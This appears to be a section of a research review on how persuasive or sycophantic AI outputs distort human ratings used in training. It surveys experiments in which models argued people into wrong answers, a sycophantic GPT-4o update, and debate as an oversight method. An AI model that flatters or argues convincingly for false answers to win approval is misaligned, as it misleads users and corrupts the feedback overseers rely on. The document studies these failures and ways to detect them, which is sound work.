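That agrees with Naveed and Fain's finding that neither of their sycophantic personas outscored the baseline. Both results suggest that ordinary models are already about as agreeable as people want, at least for decisions and policy discussions. Training on approval may therefore push a model towards agreement only up to a point. The limit probably depends on the task, since someone with money at stake has more use for a correction than someone describing a quarrel with a friend.

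In most of these experiments, people rated replies to themselves, whereas many annotators rate replies to strangers. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and judge the chatbot. Enthusiasm was associated with favourable judgments, and obvious flattery or eagerness to please with unfavourable ones. Uncritical agreement had mixed associations. An annotator reading a stranger's conversation may therefore penalise obvious flattery but not quiet agreement. Agreement can still appeal to people who weren't part of the conversation. In another version of Cheng and colleagues' experiment, 804 people read about another person's dispute and imagined being that person. They too rated the sycophantic reply 9% higher.

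### From belief to action

People's beliefs also don't reliably predict what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments in which chatbots tried to persuade nearly 15,000 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to child poverty. Signing required a name and an email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

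The researchers then compared different versions of the persuader. If people signed because they had changed their minds, the versions that most increased support for a petition should also have won the most signatures. The correlation between the two was only 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. How much people said they had learned predicted the change in their support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, but did not predict signing. In the second experiment, a strategy built on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at winning signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the strategies.

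Correlations over so few versions are very imprecise. With 15 versions the true value could be as high as about 0.55, and with eight it could be nearly 0.8. A much larger body of evidence also conflicts with the near-zero correlations. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared 22 kinds of variation between messages across 317 studies and found their relative effectiveness "strikingly similar" whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This research predates today's chatbots, but it is a good reason not to treat those correlations as settled.

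Sycophancy seems to affect belief and behaviour in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues later added a third experiment, and the version published in *Science* (2026) covers 2,405 people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 75% of participants who received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other party, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic reply.

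In the petition study, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already supported it and needed a push to act, not a change of mind. This may be the study's most useful detail for rating tasks. Approving an output takes far less effort than signing a petition, so an annotator who already agrees with the output needs even less persuasion.

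### What attitude change leaves out

Attitude-change experiments measure only changes in opinion, while a rating depends on the judge's final opinion, however the judge reached it. The two measures can rank outputs in opposite orders.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators hold a common misconception, and annotators approve an answer if they believe it after reading it. An answer that repeats the misconception persuades 5 of the 40 who knew better, so it gets 65 approvals. An answer that corrects the misconception persuades 20 of the 60 who held it, so with the 40 who already agreed it gets 60 approvals. The correction changes four times as many minds, so it would count as more persuasive in a persuasion experiment, but a reward model trained on these approvals would score it lower.

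The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen wherever many annotators share a view before they start. An output can win approval by agreeing with the annotator, without changing any opinion, and repeated training can make such outputs more common. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people too much. Studies of how well an AI changes people's minds could not have predicted that failure, so a small persuasive effect doesn't guarantee that ratings are sound.

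There is a good case for treating approval and belief as closely linked. On a factual question, marking an answer as correct is almost the same as believing it. An annotator who doesn't know the boiling point of ethanol, reads "78 °C" and accepts it has both approved the answer and come to believe it. Anything that makes such a claim more believable will also raise its rating. There is also some evidence of a causal link. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two datasets on fear-based messages, each with about 200 people. The data fitted better with the idea that judging a message effective leads people to be persuaded by it than with the reverse. But the surveys measured everything at one time, so they are weak evidence about cause.

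This argument is convincing when the question has a checkable answer, the task is to judge correctness, and the annotator starts without a view. Experiments on how people come to believe unfamiliar claims should then be a fair guide to ratings. The argument is weaker for preference labels, because an annotator can pick the likelier of two answers while believing neither, and weaker still for long answers, where approving the whole does not mean accepting every claim. It does not help when annotators start with a wrong belief, because they can sincerely approve a wrong answer without changing their minds. For factual tasks, the false approval rate is therefore the right measure, because it includes such approvals whatever the annotator believed beforehand.

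## Experiments in which an AI argues for a wrong answer that can be checked

Researchers can calculate a false approval rate for quiz questions, exam problems and factual claims, but not for most political opinions. In several experiments, an AI argues for a wrong answer to one of these checkable questions, and the researchers count how many people accept it.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, ran a persuasion experiment that used questions with right answers and paid for accuracy. They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific, 888 to take a quiz and 354 to act as persuaders. The quiz had ten two-option questions, a mixture of trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For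 each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They banned web searches and AI tools, so quiz takers could use only their own knowledge and what the persuader told them.

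People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with finance and conspiracy questions. People working alone got 75.3% of those right, compared with 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

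We can use the signal detection formulas to identify what kind of change this was if we treat each quiz taker as a judge who accepts or rejects the persuader's answer. People working alone are the neutral case. They would pick a right answer 70.2% of the time and its wrong alternative 29.8% of the time.

| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy on an even mix | Discriminability | Criterion |
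|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% | 1.1 | 0 |
| Human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 70.2% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 68.8% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| None (follow-up) | 75.3% | 24.7% | 75.3% | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 83.6% | 42.2% | 70.7% | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Claude's arguments raised the false approval rate by half. They made people more willing to accept whatever Claude argued for, but barely changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers fell by only 1.4 points. DeepSeek's arguments lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer by about as much, and also made them somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

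The calculation is rough because it pools very different kinds of people and questions. The researchers also report compliance, the share of answers that matched the one the persuader argued for. With only two options, compliance with arguments for the right answer should equal accuracy, but for Claude compliance was 88.6% and accuracy was 82.4%. The compliance figures give a discriminability of about 1.3 and a slightly larger shift in the criterion.

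Average accuracy can improve while an AI leads some people to abandon right answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after participants read an AI's analysis. Yet all but one of the models also led a non-trivial share of people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

The quiz takers had a financial incentive to answer correctly, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers Claude argued for. The experiment had no unpaid group, so it doesn't show whether the money helped. Claude persuaded people without long conversations. It wrote about 70 words per question over roughly two turns, which is shorter than many chatbot answers, while human persuaders wrote 14 words per question. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely",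 predicted compliance more reliably than length did, though such words may just accompany other features of Claude's style.

### What the argument adds to the bare answer

People may follow advice just because it is advice, so some of the effect in the quiz might have appeared even if Claude had named an answer without giving reasons. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in one of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They gave 420 psychology students 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then returned to five of the questions with an AI adviser. The last was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued against that answer.

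Some students talked with the adviser, which ran on GPT-4.5, while others saw only one line stating that the other option was correct. After the conversation, 42% of students gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after the single line, so most of the effect came from the arguments or the exchange itself. The conversations were probably short, since those in the first experiment of the series averaged 1.2 minutes.

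The experiment also varied across students whether the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions or wrong on all four. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question.

| Share who gave up their right answer | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
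| One-line hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust a bad adviser, but those who did not see them followed an adviser about as readily whether it had been wrong four times or right four times (the difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Annotators usually submit a label without learning whether the answer they approved was correct, so their situation is closer to that of the students who did not see the answers.

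Quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues became more resistant to Claude's persuasion as the quiz went on, but not to that of human persuaders. Claude's lead over the humans started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came from the wrong answers, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question, while compliance with right answers stayed roughly steady.

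People seem to have complied less with an AI after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers counted someone as having caught the AI if they stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. With DeepSeek it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%, but with a human persuader it hardly changed. People who catch an AI probably know more than those who don't, so some of the drop may reflect that difference rather than anything they learned from the experience.

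The two studies' results are compatible if people recognize a bad adviser only on questions they already know the answers to. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers got 70% right on their own, whereas students in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues got 49%, about the same as guessing. If so, annotators may grow warier of a model over a working day when they rate answers in a familiar field, but not when they know little about the subject.

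### Checkable in principle and checkable in practice

Even when an answer can be checked in principle, the person judging it may not be able to check it in the time allowed and with the tools provided. A trivia answer takes seconds to check with a search engine, but Liu and colleagues' quiz takers didn't have one, so anyone who didn't already know an answer couldn't check it. Nobody could check the forecasts in the same quiz until the events had happened.

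Companies face the same gap when they give annotators three minutes to rate a response about medication doses. The question has a right answer, but the label records how plausible the response seemed. The false approval rate therefore depends on the judge, the time limit and the tools as much as on the answers. The experiments below differ mainly in the resources available to the judge.

### Exam problems beyond the judge's ability

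Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, deliberately chose answers their judges could not check. They showed 125 high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's top engineering colleges. Each person saw the model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned 3 dollars plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

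The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25, which saw different material alongside the answer:

- nothing else;
- the model's reasoning trace, the long working text it produces before answering;
- a summary of that trace;
- an explanation, written afterwards, arguing that the answer was right;
- an explanation giving the case for and the case against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Discriminability |
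|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.4 |
| Case for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.4 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.5 |

The fourth column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. Unlike the false approval rate in the third column, it also depends on how many right answers people accept. The group that saw only the answer had the worst false trust, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers than the group that read the case for the answer.

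The values in the discriminability column, calculated from Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates, are about as high for the reasoning trace as for the two-sided explanation. This supports a weaker conclusion than theirs, which is that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right from wrong. The trace made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation helped less with right answers but was better for spotting wrong ones, which is a good reason to prefer it when approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

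The samples are also small, at about 100 wrong answers per group, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance. The evidence that showing both sides helps is therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

Participants also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the case for the answer helpful in 83% of responses, the two-sided explanation in 72% and the trace in 57%. The case for the answer also had the highest false approval rate. If annotators rate explanations the same way, a reward model will learn to score one-sided advocacy higher than a balanced account that includes the answer's weaknesses.

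### Errors and evidence on the screen

A judge may miss a mistake even with everything needed to spot it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare 70 dollars an hour to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers left GPT-5's analysis intact but planted an error in the conclusion, so the evidence against the conclusion was directly above it.

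Participants rejected an estimated 25% of wrong answers when the answers were short, 54% when they were medium-length and 31% when they were long. They approved 71% to 81% of right answers across the three lengths.

The evidence for an advantage of medium length is weak. The researchers sorted existing answers by word count instead of writing each answer in three lengths, so each length contained only two or three wrong answers. One unusually obvious error could produce the whole pattern. "Long" also meant at most 150 words, which most chatbots routinely exceed. The high overall approval rate is more informative, because the participants were well paid, were explicitly told to judge correctness, and did not need to look anything up.

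In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two evidence documents, and had five minutes before the material disappeared. They then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

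People used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones. It made no significant difference whether the AI also argued for its verdict, explained why it was uncertain, or gave no explanation. People used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts when the AI argued for them and 35.5% when it gave no explanation.

Access to evidence may be why the argument did so little harm here. Nearly everyone opened documents, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. Participants could also choose to do more research, which is a milder response than calling an answer wrong and one that annotators choosing between two replies rarely have. The explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. 83% of participants without an explanation did so, compared with 55% and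 57% in the two groups that had one.

In three pilot sessions without the time limit, people concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers added the limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. In two further sessions, people focused more on the AI. Five people are not much evidence, but commercial annotation also combines a time limit with a question about the AI's output.

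In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was correct most of the time but not always, then had them research its long answers online. People were more confident in the answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look for pages that agree with it.

Some people pay little attention to an AI's explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked paid online participants to predict which university students would drop out, and showed them an AI's suggestion with an explanation. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation to test participants' attention. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice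 before deciding.

The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. They generally spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. Quick decisions were no less accurate than slow ones in this task, so skimming was often sensible. Skimming becomes a problem for a reward signal when the annotator and the model make the same mistake, because annotators read least when the model agrees with them.

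### Debate and the single adviser

Researchers who expect AI systems to surpass their human judges have looked for ways to make answers easier to check. One is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and then a less knowledgeable judge picks a winner. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can ask it questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes consultancy as a simulation of the supervision in RLHF.

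The early studies with human judges used hard questions about long stories, and their results depended on what the judge could verify:

- Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people who had only limited access to the text.
- In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters could see the story and the judges could not, but debaters could show judges quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser.
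- Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters whose quotations a program checked against the story. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

Verified quotations let a judge who can't read the story check part of the question. The judge knows that a quoted sentence is in the story, and an opponent can quote another sentence that changes its meaning. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers, which made the judges less accurate because the advisers were wrong half the time.

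Newer studies test judges on real-world facts about which they already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The adviser lowered accuracy most among people who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited similar numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short turns each. The judges had no source text or checked quotations. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

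The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with the single adviser is weaker than it looks. People in the debate group happened to start ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. Their final accuracy was nine points higher, but with fewer than a hundred judges in each group, that gap could be due to chance. Debate seems to help modestly when judges have nothing to verify, and at 57.6% accuracy they still accept the wrong side more than two times in five.

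Majority votes were more accurate than individual judgments, rising from 43.1% correct to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Judgments made after a debate with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so confidence helped identify correct answers. People who heard from a single adviser became more confident but not more accurate, so a company would gain less by trusting its most confident annotators in ordinary ratings than after a debate.

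Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler version. Half of their 192 participants read arguments for both possible answers before an open-ended conversation with GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually right. Reading both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

Whether true arguments persuade better than false ones seems to depend on what the judge knows. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who never saw the correct answers discussed questions with an adviser. When the adviser disagreed with them on questions where they felt confident, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. This comparison is exploratory, and the adviser's record may have contributed to the gap. There was no such gap with the one-line hint, so the conversation itself seems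 to have exposed some bad arguments. On the questions where students felt least sure, true and false arguments were equally persuasive. In the fourth experiment, all participants learned the correct answers as they went. GPT-5 won 63% of its final arguments for a false answer, while human advisers won 33%.

### The designs closest to annotation

The experiments by Friedman and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues most resemble a rating task, because paid participants read a finished output and say whether it is correct, with no conversation. Palod and colleagues also pay for each correct judgment and use several versions of the text around the same answer. Warren and colleagues add a time limit and documents, as some annotation projects do. The quiz by Liu and colleagues has a much larger sample and the cleanest comparison with unaided judgment, but its AI was instructed to win, and the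 judge answered a question rather than grading a reply.

None of these judges were selected and trained as annotators are, worked from a long guide, or did the job for weeks. Most judged a single answer, whereas a preference label compares two, so any persuasiveness the two answers share should cancel out. Debate is closer to this comparison because each answer has its own advocate, though the two replies in a rating task don't attack each other's mistakes. To see what selection for approval adds, researchers also need answers from the same model before and after training on ratings, as Wen and colleagues collected in 2024.

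The share of wrong answers also differs, which probably makes these experiments too optimistic. In most of them the AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a good model is wrong much less often on ordinary requests. When most answers are right, being lenient leads to fewer mistakes. Someone who tells right from wrong as well as Liu and colleagues' quiz takers, and who knows that four answers in five are right, would make the fewest mistakes by accepting about 78% of the wrong ones, far more than the 45% that Claude got accepted by arguing.

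## Experiments on accuracy incentives, annotator training and rubrics

A company that wants its annotators to approve fewer wrong answers can pay them for accuracy, give them practice with feedback, or replace the overall verdict with a rubric. The quiz takers who argued with Claude earned money for right answers and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones, but the experiment had no unpaid group, so we can't tell what effect the money had. Some experiments on political surveys and news headlines do include an unpaid group.

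### Paying for answers people could have got right

When surveys ask Americans about the economy, supporters of the president's party give more positive answers than opponents, even on matters of fact. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested how much paying for correct answers reduces this gap. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked for figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some respondents one or two dollars per correct answer. They measured bias as the share of errors that made the respondent's party look good minus the share that made it look bad. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points, although the margin of error on the reduction is nearly as large as the reduction. The share of correct answers rose from 32.3% to 36.5%, which accounts for most of the fall in errors that made the respondent's party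 look good.

In 2008 another group received no money, only a message that accurate answers were really important and that they would see their score at the end. This worked about as well as two dollars per answer. Neither the money nor the message made any difference to people who knew little about politics. Annotators' instructions usually ask for accuracy, so their labels may already include some of the message's benefit.

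Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found larger effects in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (working paper 2013, journal version 2015). Chances to win a gift card, worth about 17 cents per right answer, shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by 55%. In a second experiment, payments of between 10 cents and a dollar per right answer shrank it by 60%. Some participants there could also choose "don't know" and receive a fifth to a third of the payment for a right answer. They did so 48% of the time, and the gap shrank by 80%. Many people had apparently been giving their party's answer while aware that they didn't know the right one.

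The same paper contains a simple model of why paying only for right answers leaves such people unmoved. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which flatters the respondent's party. Let $p$ be how likely the respondent thinks it is that the flattering answer is true, $c$ the satisfaction of giving that answer, and $I$ the payment for being right. (Both $c$ and $I$ are in units of the satisfaction people get from being right without pay.) The respondent gives the flattering answer if

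$$c \geq (1+I)(1-2p)$$

Without pay, a person who thinks the answer that flatters their party has a 20% chance of being true gives it if $c$ is at least 0.6. A payment of $I = 1$ doubles this threshold to 1.2, so a person with $c = 0.8$ switches to the answer they think is true. But if the two answers seem equally likely, the threshold is zero whatever the payment, and the person may as well keep giving the flattering answer.

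For an annotator, $c$ could stand for anything other than truth that makes an answer attractive, such as a friendly tone. If the annotator suspects that the answer is wrong, enough pay for accuracy can outweigh that attraction. But a persuasive argument can raise $p$, the annotator's belief that the answer is right. Once $p$ is above one half, paying for accuracy gives the annotator another reason to approve the wrong answer. In this model, pay can stop annotators from approving answers they suspect are wrong, but it can't prevent sincere mistakes unless it also leads people to think harder or look things up.

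### Paying for answers people don't know

If that is right, paying people for accuracy should reduce errors that they make knowingly or carelessly, but should help little when they lack the knowledge. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, tested this with claims that participants were unlikely to have seen. They summarised 20 politically charged findings from academic journals and altered half of the summaries to contradict the evidence. Liberal and conservative Americans then judged each claim true or false. Some received a flat fee, and others won or lost money on every judgment.

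| Share of claims judged true | True, fits own politics | True, conflicts with it | False, fits own politics | False, conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, flat fee | 68.1% | 40.0% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| First study, 10 cents won or lost per claim | 65.8% | 46.5% | 41.8% | 25.2% |
| Second study, flat fee | 63.1% | 33.0% | 51.2% | 20.0% |
| Second study, \$1.50 won or lost per claim | 64.3% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 22.5% |

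Pay reduced the difference between welcome and unwelcome claims by 34% in the first study and 22% in the second, where the stakes were fifteen times higher. This makes it unlikely that the first payment was too small, but it doesn't show that larger payments work less well, because the studies used different recruitment sites. Even with \$1.50 at stake, people accepted 45% of the false claims that suited their politics.

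In a third study, participants who were unsure could avoid risk by judging a claim false, which neither earned nor cost them anything. Wrongly judging a claim true cost them up to \$1.50. Much of the bias remained, which Stein and colleagues take as a sign that people were confident in their mistakes. That is a problem for paying annotators to say "don't know", which works only if they notice that they don't know. An AI's explanation may make them less likely to notice. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, listening to a single adviser made people more confident but no more accurate.

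Pay also failed to reduce belief in false news. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged 16 real headlines, half of them true. In the first experiment, a bonus of up to a dollar raised the average number of correct judgments from 10.43 to 11.01. Most of the gain came from true headlines that favored the other party, which people accepted 52% of the time with the bonus and 38% without it. In the pooled data, the bonus had no significant effect on how often people accepted false headlines.

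This was a modest incentive, since participants in the first experiment needed 13 correct judgments to earn anything. Judgments of the false headlines may also have had less room to improve. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles and found that people are better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A chatbot's wrong answer about tax law is probably harder to recognise as false than an invented headline about the White House chef.

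Much larger sums don't seem to improve accuracy much either. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi puzzles that most people get wrong. The bonus for a right answer was either about \$1.30 or about \$130, more than the median student's monthly income. Students with the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on each puzzle, but they made significantly fewer errors in only one of six tasks. Depending on the task, they still got 40% to 90% of answers wrong. Economists and Harvard students asked to predict the results had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by 25% on average.

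The task that did improve included a question that students could get right by checking their first answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but anyone who checks the sum can see that it costs 5. In another task, students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer, given how rare the disease is. Spending more time on that problem does little good without a method for combining the figures.

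The experiment most relevant to persuasive wording tested repetition, which makes a statement seem truer without making it more likely to be true. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, showed 321 people a list of trivia statements, then had them judge 120 statements, half of them from the list. People called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. Some participants won or lost 5 or 10 cents on every judgment. Those participants took about half a second longer per statement, but neither discriminability nor their bias towards "true" changed significantly.

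A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Fluent writing is also easy to process, so paying annotators for accuracy might do equally little to reduce its effect. But the participants were right only about 52% of the time and had nothing to consult, so they had little means of improving their answers. An annotator with a search engine could put extra effort into checking claims, if the time limit allows it.

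### What annotators are actually rewarded for

Annotators rarely have a direct financial incentive to be right. Someone paid by the hour earns the same for a good label as for a bad one, and someone paid by the task earns more by working faster. To pay for accuracy, a company needs to know the right answer, and it has little need for an annotator's label on questions it can already answer. It can include test questions that its own staff have answered and drop annotators who do badly on them. This rewards accuracy only on the kinds of question that staff can answer reliably, which may not include the ones where persuasive wording does the most harm.

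A cheaper method is to check whether annotators agree with one another or with the company's researchers. OpenAI selected labelers for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its researchers. If annotators make independent mistakes, the majority is usually right, so agreement is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. But persuasive wording pushes people towards the same mistake. Suppose a polished wrong answer convinces 70% of annotators, and every annotator earns a 10-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague. An annotator who spots the error can expect about 3 cents for an honest label and 7 cents for siding with the majority. If the company also removes people with low agreement scores, it will tend to remove those who catch such errors.

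One of the experiments by Rathje and colleagues resembles this situation. The researchers scored each of the 998 participants by subtracting the number of false headlines they believed from the number of true ones. Some participants earned money for accuracy, some for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like, and some for both.

| Paid for | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 |
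| Accuracy | 3.01 |
| Predicting what their party would like | 1.78 |
| Both | 2.42 |

The difference between 1.78 and 2.02 could be due to chance. But people paid for both tasks did significantly worse than people paid only for accuracy, and the extra task removed more than half of the gain. Thinking about what others will approve of seems to interfere with judging what is true, even when people are paid for both. An annotator trying to guess what colleagues or the company would choose may have the same difficulty, though probably less when the subject isn't political.

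### Practice with feedback

Feedback can teach people whom to trust without teaching them to recognise a bad argument. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, seeing the correct answers made students less likely to be misled by an adviser with a bad record but more likely to be misled by one with a good record. Averaged over the two kinds of adviser, 44% of students who had received feedback gave up a right answer after a conversation, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.

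A good model is right most of the time, so annotators who regularly get feedback on its answers will come to trust it. They may then miss its occasional persuasive mistakes more often than if they had received no feedback. Test questions for annotators should probably contain many more errors than the model's ordinary output, though this could make annotators too suspicious of right answers.

Practice had a more useful effect in the quiz by Liu and colleagues. Between the first question and the tenth, people became about 14 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer that Claude argued for. Their acceptance of right answers hardly changed, so they were getting better at telling the two apart rather than just becoming more suspicious. Claude still won many arguments. A ten-question quiz is also too short to show whether the gains last for weeks or extend to new kinds of error.

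In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 persuaded people of false answers even though they got feedback throughout. Being told only "right" or "wrong" gives an annotator little to apply to the next case. Showing annotators where an answer went wrong and how to check it might teach them more, especially if later test questions contained errors of a different kind.

### Comparing outputs and scoring them with a rubric

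A rubric can specify what annotators should check, which neither pay nor a simple score does. It replaces the broad question of which output is better with many narrow ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against the other side's brief. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three levels of quality by asking for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. The judges were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. Each lawyer compared outputs in pairs on some tasks and, on others, scored each output with a rubric that legal experts had written for the task.

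| | Comparing two outputs | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality output came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking, all lawyers pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the pooled judgments always reproduced the intended ranking, and 0 that they were unrelated to it. The first row better shows how accurate a single lawyer is. Each task had about 17 comparisons between any two quality levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, and the lawyers' errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore turned modestly accurate individual judgments into an almost perfect ranking, but it would also amplify any bias that most of the lawyers shared.

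One possibility is that the lawyers preferred longer outputs. The higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs, but the lawyers preferred it in only 70.3%, so they didn't always choose by length. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had Claude rewrite the lower-quality outputs to be longer than the higher-quality ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of the new pairs. They preferred the higher-quality output in only 43.7% of them.

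If being longer helped the best output as much as being shorter hurt it, and nothing else changed, length accounts for half of the drop, or 13.3 percentage points. The best output's original lead over an even split was 20.3 points, so about 66% of that lead was associated with length. If length favoured neither side, the lawyers would choose the best output 57% of the time. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may also have affected the rubric scores.

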